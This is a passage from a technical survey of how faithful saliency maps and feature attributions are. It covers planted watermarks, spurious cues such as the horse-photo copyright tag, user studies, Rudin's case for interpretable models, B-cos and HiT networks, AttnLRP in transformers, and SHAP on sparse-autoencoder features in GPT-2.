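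How well a method did also depended on the artefact. The maps marked watermarks more reliably when the evidence was a watermark's presence than when it was its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs "negative" by default when there is none. The networks must have relied more on the artefact as their accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP's maps of watermarks showed a clear increase. SHAP also marked conspicuous watermarks more strongly than faint ones, though people need the most help with the faint ones.

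The standard of 100% is probably too strict. Suppose a network's logit for the positive class is 10·w − 5 + z, where w is 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if it isn't, and z depends on the bird and lies between −4 and 4. The logit is positive exactly when the watermark is present, so the network is always right and the bird never changes its decision. But the bird still changes the logit, so a faithful map of the logit should give the bird some of the score. High accuracy limits how often the other pixels alter a decision, but it doesn't limit how far they move the output. This may explain some of the missing 31%, although it doesn't explain why most maps hardly changed as the networks came to depend on the artefact.

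In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised r above 0.5, so the bird also helped predict the label. They used the Shapley value to divide a network's accuracy between the artefact and the rest of the image. For a perfect network, the artefact's share should be at least 1.5 − r, or 0.7 when r = 0.8. Most maps did not follow this formula, but the formula is a doubtful standard. At r = 1, a network could ignore the watermark and recognise the birds, and the formula would still assign the watermark half the credit, because it measures how well the watermark predicts the label rather than whether the network uses it.

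The test also works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They trained networks that use attention and treated the attention weights as a saliency map. Because the labels were random, the networks could reach their accuracy of more than 97% only by using the articles. Yet over 11 training runs, the articles received on average 10.3% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

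### Faults in the data, the network and the test image

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked which kinds of fault a map can expose. They compared maps from 15 methods in four situations:

| Fault | How the researchers produced it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest | Most maps marked the background |
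| Wrong labels | Switched the labels of 10% of the training images | The maps looked much like those of a network trained on the correct labels |
| Damaged network | Replaced trained weights with random numbers, starting at the top | Guided backpropagation and similar methods did not register damage to the higher layers |
| Unfamiliar image | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet | The maps often looked like those of a network trained on clothes |

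For the background, the measure was structural similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map that marks the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done best when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. This is probably because squaring concentrates the map's values in a few pixels, so the map looks unlike an evenly bright background even if those pixels lie in the background.

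Adebayo and colleagues also used a more lenient standard, on which every method scored at least 0.78 and VarGrad scored 0.98. They made that standard by weighting the background with the method's own map of the scene without the animal. A high score therefore shows that the method marks the background the same way with or without the animal, but not that its marks are right.

The background also may not have been the only cause. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds without animals, so the background was enough for a correct answer. But Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data that was also highly accurate on the animals alone. In the small network at B, either input is likewise enough by itself. If the bird classifier works in the same way, a map that gives the animal half of the score may be correct. A dog-shaped hole in a bamboo forest also reveals a dog, so even a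 map confined to the background could reflect the animal's outline.

The result for wrong labels is similarly open to question. When one network was trained with an image's correct label and another with its wrong label, the SSIM between their maps was between 0.73 and 0.99, which suggests that maps won't help find mislabelled images. But the second network was only 93.2% accurate on its training images. If the researchers measured this against the switched labels, the network's predictions differed from 6.8% of the labels, and these could include up to two thirds of the wrong ones. Similar maps would be expected for any image whose wrong label the network hadn't learned.

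For the unfamiliar images, comparing the maps by visual similarity gave a different result from comparing their pixel rankings. When a network trained on digits received a picture of clothes, its gradient map had an SSIM of 0.70 with the map from the clothes network, but the rank correlation was close to zero. A person looking at the two maps would probably miss the difference in how they rank the pixels.

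### Cues that someone suspects and cues that nobody does

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user, unlike the experimenters in the background test, doesn't know where to look. They planted three spurious cues, features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with one class in a collection of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs.

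To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% moved to the class that went with the cue, they counted the network as defective. If fewer than 10% moved for any cue and class, they counted it as sound. They then compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays: defective / sound network | Knee X-rays: defective / sound network | Dog photographs: defective / sound network |
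|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The figures are SSIM scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can detect a visible cue if the user already suspects it, and the first number in each pair supports this. The second number should be low, because a sound network doesn't base its decision on the tag, but it is often almost as high as the first, and for gradient maps of dogs it is higher. So a user who saw the tag marked could not safely infer that the network relied on it.

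The measurement may exaggerate these false alarms. An ideal map is dark everywhere except at the tag, so any mostly dark map will match it in most windows. A network can also count as sound when the tag changes its logits but seldom changes the predicted class, and a map that marks the tag for such a network isn't entirely wrong.

For cues that the user doesn't suspect, the study compared the maps of a defective and a sound network on images without the cue. High similarity would mean that the maps don't reveal the defect. Guided backpropagation scored between 0.64 and 0.75, but the other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, which is close to what the paper calls weak similarity. By this measure, the two networks' maps differed for those three methods, so the scores support the paper's pessimistic conclusion only for guided backpropagation.

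A simpler reason to expect no warning is that a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image, and a user normally has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with. Even the maps of two sound networks might differ this much, and the study did not compare any.

None of the four methods revealed the blurred background as the cue, even when the researchers knew that it was. A map shows which part of the image matters but not which property of that part. If a map marks the background, the network may be using its colour, the objects in it or the blur.

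These results show that maps are of limited use for finding faults. Maps help most when the user already suspects a visible cue, but the user can then add or remove the cue and run the network again, which shows more clearly than a map whether the network relies on it.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Researchers have nevertheless used saliency maps to find a cue they had not suspected. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patterns in an image as a long list of numbers and makes a linear decision from them. Both had to recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. They did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier, but on sheep the figures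 were 74.0% and 49.6%.

The researchers used LRP to explain the decisions. For a photograph of a horse, the network's map marked the animal, but the Fisher vector classifier's map marked the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. That classifier's average map over many horse photographs was also bright in that corner. When the researchers removed the tag from the photograph, the Fisher vector classifier's map changed completely, while the network's map stayed much the same.

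Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer labeled it a horse. It did label a photograph of a sports car in a meadow as a horse once they pasted the tag onto it. These tests confirm, without relying on the map, that the tag influenced the classifier's decisions.

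Several circumstances made the tag easier to find. It was visible, and it was usually in the same part of the picture. The researchers also had a second model whose maps marked the horse, which made the bright corner in the first model's maps stand out. LRP was more reliable here than in a deep network, because the Fisher vector classifier lacks the long chain of layers that can erase the influence of the class. Finally, the tag was present in the images that the researchers examined, whereas the 2022 study tested for unsuspected cues on images that did not contain them.

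The same researchers found another cue, which they had missed when looking through maps by hand, using a program called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. For the Fisher vector classifier, it separated the horse photographs into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide ones. For the deep network, it revealed an unexpected group of aeroplane photographs in which the maps marked the border. The researchers had padded images to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

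The maps in these cases only had to suggest something to test, so they could have been wrong about the exact contribution of every pixel and still led to the tag. The published discoveries also don't show how often a bright region suggests a cause that a test then rules out.

### Comparing maps with an expert's outline

Medical researchers often have no planted cause, but they do have doctors who can outline the diseased area. A natural test is to measure how much of the map falls inside the outline. Like other comparisons with human annotations, this measures plausibility, and good or poor overlap can each have two causes:

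| | Network relied on the lesion | Network relied on a hospital tag |
|---|---|---|
| Map marks the lesion | Good overlap, faithful | Good overlap, unfaithful |
| Map marks the tag | Poor overlap, unfaithful | Poor overlap, faithful |

The overlap is the same in both columns, so it can't be used to distinguish a bad map from a bad network. The case in the second column is realistic. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Marcus Badgeley and others in which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. A faithful map of that network could differ from what every radiologist would mark.

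Bach and colleagues used a similar comparison to study classifiers rather than to test maps. They divided the average score per pixel outside the box around an object by the average inside it. They trusted the maps, and concluded from this ratio that the Fisher vector classifier relied more on the surroundings than the network did, especially for boats and aeroplanes. Someone who trusted the classifier instead could use the same ratio to criticise the maps.

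Other evidence is needed to choose between these readings. For boats, the maps mostly marked the water, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the Fisher vector classifier a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it classified the image as "aeroplane". This is consistent with the classifier depending on water. In a medical study, the researchers could first alter or remove the lesion and check whether the output changes. Poor overlap between the map and the lesion is evidence against the map only if it does.

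Good overlap with a lesion is also weak evidence that a map is faithful. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map can cover a lesion because of the image's structure or how it was prepared. In the malignant breast scan they show, every method that explains a particular class marked the lesion, although the methods' average scores differed considerably in tests that deleted the marked patches.

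### What people conclude from the maps

A map could be imperfect and still help people judge a network. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings were:

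| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels, but most did so because its predictions were wrong. They also relied on the predictions when the researchers randomized a classifier's top layer or gave it unfamiliar breeds. The maps were important only in the case of the misleading background. Most participants in that case said the map didn't highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. Everyone saw a map, so the study can't show how people would have judged without one. Adebayo and colleagues add that participants may depend less on the predictions in tasks where they can't recognize a wrong answer.

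The 2022 study included a comparison group and had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user, and another that finds the training images with the most influence on a prediction. On the same scale, the medians were:

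| Participants saw | No warning: sound network | No warning: defective network | Warning: sound network | Warning: defective network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, and that with a warning, only the concept scores led people to reject the defective network. The maps did have some effect, since people who saw them rated the defective network 3, while those who saw only its predictions rated it 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the warning didn't lower that rating. The false alarms may explain why. On dog photographs, SmoothGrad maps matched the tag almost as closely for sound networks as for defective ones, so people could learn little from seeing the tag marked.

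Studies of other tasks have had similar results. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Ahmed Alqaraawi and others in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its answers for new images. They also cite a large study by Giang Nguyen and others in which saliency maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did.

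## Changing the model so that its explanation is exact

Attribution methods usually have to explain whichever network results from training. The alternative is to choose a model whose own calculation serves as the explanation, the simplest example being a linear model. If a lender scores applicants by 3·income − 2·debt, the two weights describe the model's behaviour completely. They show how much income and debt each contribute to a score and how any change in either would affect it.

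ReLU networks already come close to this. Near almost any input, the same ReLUs stay active, and the network computes a weighted sum plus a constant. In the small network, the rules at A and B are both exact, but neither shows where the other starts to apply. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, note that such linear summaries are accurate but hard for people to interpret, and usually do poorly on tests of explanations. It is harder to find a rule that people can read and that still holds when the input changes.

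### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An interpretable model is usually one whose form is restricted so that people can follow it, such as a short list of rules, though she says no single definition suits every field. Her argument has three main premises:

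1. An explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. A partly unfaithful explanation isn't good enough when the stakes are high. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users don't know which.
3. An interpretable model of similar accuracy often exists.

The first premise fits the explanations Rudin mainly has in mind, which are simple models that imitate a complex one. The simple model can give the same answers while using different features. For example, if criminal history is correlated with race, a simple model may predict arrests from race and closely match a model that never uses race. But a saliency map can describe something narrower than the whole model. The gradient at A describes the effect of small changes exactly, although it doesn't reproduce the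 network.

Rudin also objects that saliency maps leave out too much. In her example, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a husky. Even a map that correctly shows where the evidence is doesn't show how the network uses it.

Jacovi and Goldberg would answer the second premise by measuring how faithful an explanation is and deciding whether that is enough. This is reasonable for a developer looking for ideas to test, but it doesn't help a judge with one defendant, because an average over many cases doesn't show whether the explanation of that defendant's case is right. Rudin is more optimistic about finding faults, and says that even an explanation of an opaque model would have exposed a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The user studies by Adebayo and colleagues give less reason for confidence.

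The third premise is empirical, and Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful data. COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

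- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

She also gives a general reason to expect such models to exist. When many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. She calls this group of models the Rashomon set. Her argument is plausible but not guaranteed to hold, because thousands of image networks could be equally accurate and all be opaque.

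For images, Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. The sum is easy to follow, but the similarities still come from a deep network, and readers can't see why it gives two heads a high similarity score.

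Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies may earn less from them. She proposes forbidding opaque models for certain important decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require organizations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

A transparent model doesn't remove every difficulty with attribution. Suppose the three rules predict that a 19-year-old man with five prior offences will be arrested. The prediction stays the same if only his age is changed to 30, or if only his record is changed to no offences. As at B, one number per feature can't express this, but anyone can see from the rules that either his age or his record was enough.

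### Networks that align their weights with the input

An ordinary unit computes |w|·|x|·cos θ, where |w| and |x| are the lengths of its weights and inputs as vectors and θ is the angle between them. Böhle and colleagues fix the length of w at 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x) = |x| · |cos θ|^B · (sign of cos θ)

With B = 2, a cosine of 0.5 gives a quarter of the maximum output instead of half. The same output can be written as

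[|cos θ|^(B−1) · w] · x

Each layer scales its original weights by a factor that depends on the input, then multiplies its input by the resulting matrix. Multiplying all these matrices together gives a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)·x. A pixel's contribution to a class is its value times the corresponding weight in W(x), and the contributions add up to the class's logit.

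To keep this property, Böhle and colleagues removed the ReLUs, max pooling and the usual normalization layers. In the larger networks, each unit outputs the larger of two B-cos values.

A B-cos unit gives its maximum output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input. Training rewards large logits for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. When Böhle and colleagues draw W(x) as an image, the image often resembles the object, which makes the explanation more plausible.

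They also train each logit as a separate yes-or-no decision, without a softmax. Adding the same function to every logit would therefore change the probabilities, so Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to logit gradients doesn't apply.

Black pixels are normally coded as zeros, so they can't contribute. Böhle and colleagues let them contribute by giving each pixel six values: red, green, blue, and one minus each of these. But the contributions then measure the difference from six zeros, which is not the code of any colour.

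The accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, were:

| Network | Ordinary version | B-cos version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| Inception v3 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

Longer training raised the B-cos DenseNet's accuracy to 74.4%. The extra computation was a larger drawback, as training and using the model took up to 60% longer. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% but made the maps better at locating objects.

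To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right photograph. The B-cos contributions came close to a perfect score and beat every other method they applied to the same networks, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. But a map that spread its score evenly over the right photograph would also get a perfect score, so the test can't show whether the details of a map are correct.

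### A transformer that adds up its patches

Attention mixes information from all the patches of an image, so a patch's numbers in a late layer no longer describe that patch alone. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* introduces HiT (Hindered Transformer), a network that prevents most of this mixing.

Vision transformers usually have a classification token, an extra list of numbers that collects information for the final decision. In an ordinary transformer, this token also passes through nonlinear layers. HiT instead processes the patches separately and only adds their attention-weighted values to the token. The final token is a sum, and applying the linear classifier to each term gives

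logit = sum of s · v over all patches and layers

where s is a patch's attention weight and v is what the patch would add to the logit if its weight were 1. HiT divides the constant terms equally among the patches, so a patch without any evidence can still receive a small score.

This design reduces accuracy more than B-cos did in convolutional networks. The base version of HiT reached 75.0% on ImageNet, while DeiT-B, an ordinary transformer, reached 81.1%, so HiT made about a third more errors. On five smaller datasets, it was between 5 and 7 percentage points less accurate.

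The restriction on mixing information between patches appears to be an important reason for HiT's lower accuracy. HiT averages neighbouring patches in some layers. Replacing this averaging with small trained convolutions raised the accuracy of one version from 65.6% to 75.9%, but mixed the patches' information more thoroughly and made their contributions harder to separate.

HiT's maps did well on insertion and deletion tests. On photographs of cars, with zeros in place of the missing regions, the areas were:

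| Map of the same HiT network | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| HiT's own contributions | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.16 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights from different layers. When the researchers blurred the missing regions instead, HiT's lead over Grad-CAM was often smaller, and on photographs of pets both scored 0.60 on insertion. This may seem odd, since HiT's explanation is an exact account of its calculation.

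### When an exact account fails to predict a change

To explain a decision, B-cos and HiT treat a quantity that depends on the input as fixed: the cosine-based factor in B-cos and the attention weight in HiT.

For example, a B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) might receive the input (3, 4). The input has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is 5 · 0.36 = 1.8. The scaled weights are (0.6, 0), so x1 contributes 1.8 and x2 contributes 0. But setting x2 to zero raises the output by 1.2, to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights.

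The gradient reflects this effect. At (3, 4) it is about (0.98, −0.29), so increasing x2 lowers the output. Multiplying the gradient by the inputs gives scores of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. The unit therefore has two complete sets of scores that differ on whether x2 matters.

The same problem arises in HiT because its attention weights come from a softmax over all the patches. Suppose two patches each have a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5. Each contributes 2, and the logit is 4. If one patch is blocked, the other gets a weight of 1 and the logit is still 4. Exact contributions therefore need not predict what happens when something is removed, though these examples don't show how large such errors are in trained networks.

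If each term in a model depends on only one input, the terms' contributions predict how the output will change when an input changes. Rudin gives the example of a scoring table for predicting arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, for a predicted risk of 73.1%. If the same person were 30, they would lose the age point and the predicted risk would be 50.0%.

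Additive models use the same principle but allow each term to be a curve. In a 2018 competition on credit data, organized by FICO, entrants had to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model won a special prize. A lender using such a model can calculate from the separate terms how any change would affect the model's score, although this doesn't show whether the applicant would repay.

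### Training a network for better maps

A less drastic option is to keep the network's design and change how it is trained, for example by adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Böhle and colleagues cite work suggesting that this makes weights align better with the input and may make gradient maps easier to interpret. Better alignment alone is evidence only that the maps are plausible, but robust training has also lowered infidelity on handwritten digits.

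Another approach is to prepare the network for a removal test. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) describes F-Fidelity, which first fine-tunes the network with altered data. This should make damaged images more familiar to the network, but as with ROAR, the test then measures a changed network rather than the original.

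Arrighi and colleagues studied contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar internal representations to images of the same class and different representations to images of different classes. After this training, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on the representations. They compared ordinary training with two versions of contrastive training. One used supervised contrastive loss, which compares many images at once, and the other used triplet loss, which compares each image with one from its own class and one from another.

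They ran the comparison on CIFAR-10 and on 50 ImageNet classes, repeating each training run five times. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the area under the curve when pixels are removed in the order given by Grad-CAM, where a smaller area is better.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 area | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.32 | 0.37 | 89.17 | 0.17 |
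| Supervised contrastive | 94.83 | 0.27 | 85.85 | 0.10 |
| Triplet | 94.68 | 0.32 | 82.55 | 0.19 |

Supervised contrastive training gave the best removal scores, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than three percentage points. It also made the Grad-CAM maps of different ImageNet classes more alike, raising their average structural similarity from 0.20 to 0.34.

Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary network's maps may be no less faithful. Contrastive networks may handle damaged images better, which would make the removal test more reliable. Their training also differed in using stronger colour alterations and, on ImageNet, blurred images, which could have made them more tolerant of damage. A comparison with random removal would help to show whether the contrastive networks have better maps or just respond differently to any removal.

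Comparing raw areas between networks is also risky. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* points out that removal curves from different models aren't directly comparable if the models express confidence differently, so it rescales the curves first.

### Passing relevance through attention

Redesigning and retraining a large language model is expensive, so researchers have also adapted LRP to ordinary transformers. Attention multiplies a word's weight by its value, and both depend on the input. CP-LRP, a version by Ameen Ali and colleagues, treats the weight as fixed and gives all the relevance to the value, much as HiT does. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations left out the layers between the attention steps.

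AttnLRP, by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance equally between the weight and the value. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a closely related form that multiplies the input by a gradient computed with modified local rules. This requires only one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the basic operations that software records as a model runs, so the method can work with many model designs.

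Rules for separate operations can make the scores depend on the order of those operations. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, demonstrate this for AttnLRP's equal split with the product 2·3·4 = 24:

| Order of multiplication | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2·3)·4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2·(3·4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the product by 24, regardless of the order. As with DeepLIFT, the scores partly depend on how someone arranged the calculation.

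You et al. then built two small networks for handwritten digits with the same weights but a different order of multiplication in the attention step. They left out the softmax, so both networks computed the same function. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.07 and −0.07 with the effect of removing each pixel. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removal. Giving equivalent networks the same explanation therefore didn't ensure that the explanation predicted the effect of an intervention.

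They also tested BERT on sentences from film reviews. The second column shows the correlation with the effect of removing each word alone. The third summarizes the network's score as words are removed from the highest-ranked down.

| Ranking of words | Correlation with single removals | Score as top words are removed (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of single removals | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.36 |
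| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 |

CP-LRP predicts the effect of removing a single word better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP is better at choosing words to remove together. Choosing those words by the measured effect of removing each one alone works worse than using either method. This can happen if either of two words is sufficient, like the inputs at B. Low agreement with the effects of single removals is therefore a failure only if the scores are supposed to predict those effects.

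You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's lower correlation to the softmax rule. But CP-LRP also avoids the equal split, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule. On longer film reviews, the difference almost disappeared, with correlations of 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP.

### Scoring features inside a language model

Because a score for a pixel or word doesn't show which of its properties mattered, some researchers attribute a decision to features inside the network instead. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize. A researcher can switch a feature off or strengthen it to see how the model's behavior changes.

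In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested such attributions on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Their autoencoder used 32,768 features to describe one layer. They trained two classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features. The linear probe was 76.1% accurate, and the other, a small neural network, was 73.5%.

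They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to explain the probes. For 116 features, they then strengthened each one inside GPT-2 and measured how the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed. The rank correlations between the average attributions and these effects were:

| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
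| Linear probe, its weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small network, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Small network, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods give identical scores for a linear probe. The agreement of 0.26 on importance, which Xie and Al-Moubayed call moderate, is too weak to identify the important features reliably. For the small network, the methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods isn't a substitute for an intervention.

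The result for direction is less informative than it looks. For the linear probe, the average attribution of a feature is

weight · [average activity in the test sentences − average activity in the background sentences]

The background sentences provide the baseline and come from the same collection as the test sentences, so a feature's average activity should be nearly equal in the two groups. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activity of 0.50 in the test sentences. If its average in the 100 background sentences is 0.52, its attribution is −0.04. If that average is 0.48, the attribution is +0.04. The sign therefore depends largely on chance, which could explain why the weights alone predicted direction better.

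Attributions for individual sentences avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the effect of switching off each active feature. For the linear probe, the average correlation was 0.20 for importance and 0.14 for direction. For the small network, the averages were 0.08 and 0.09. Agreement was still weak, but the sentence-level attributions predicted direction better than the averaged ones.

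The attributions also explained the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. A feature can help a probe recognize a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful", so an attribution could fail this test and still be faithful to the probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the test because they wanted to know what mattered to the language model.

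In a final experiment, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They measured how often an attribution method ranked a feature affected by the edit above an unaffected one, where chance is 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a positive or negative clause, but 0.52 when they deleted the word that carried the sentiment. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the deleted word's features are no longer active, so their scores in the remaining sentence are small.
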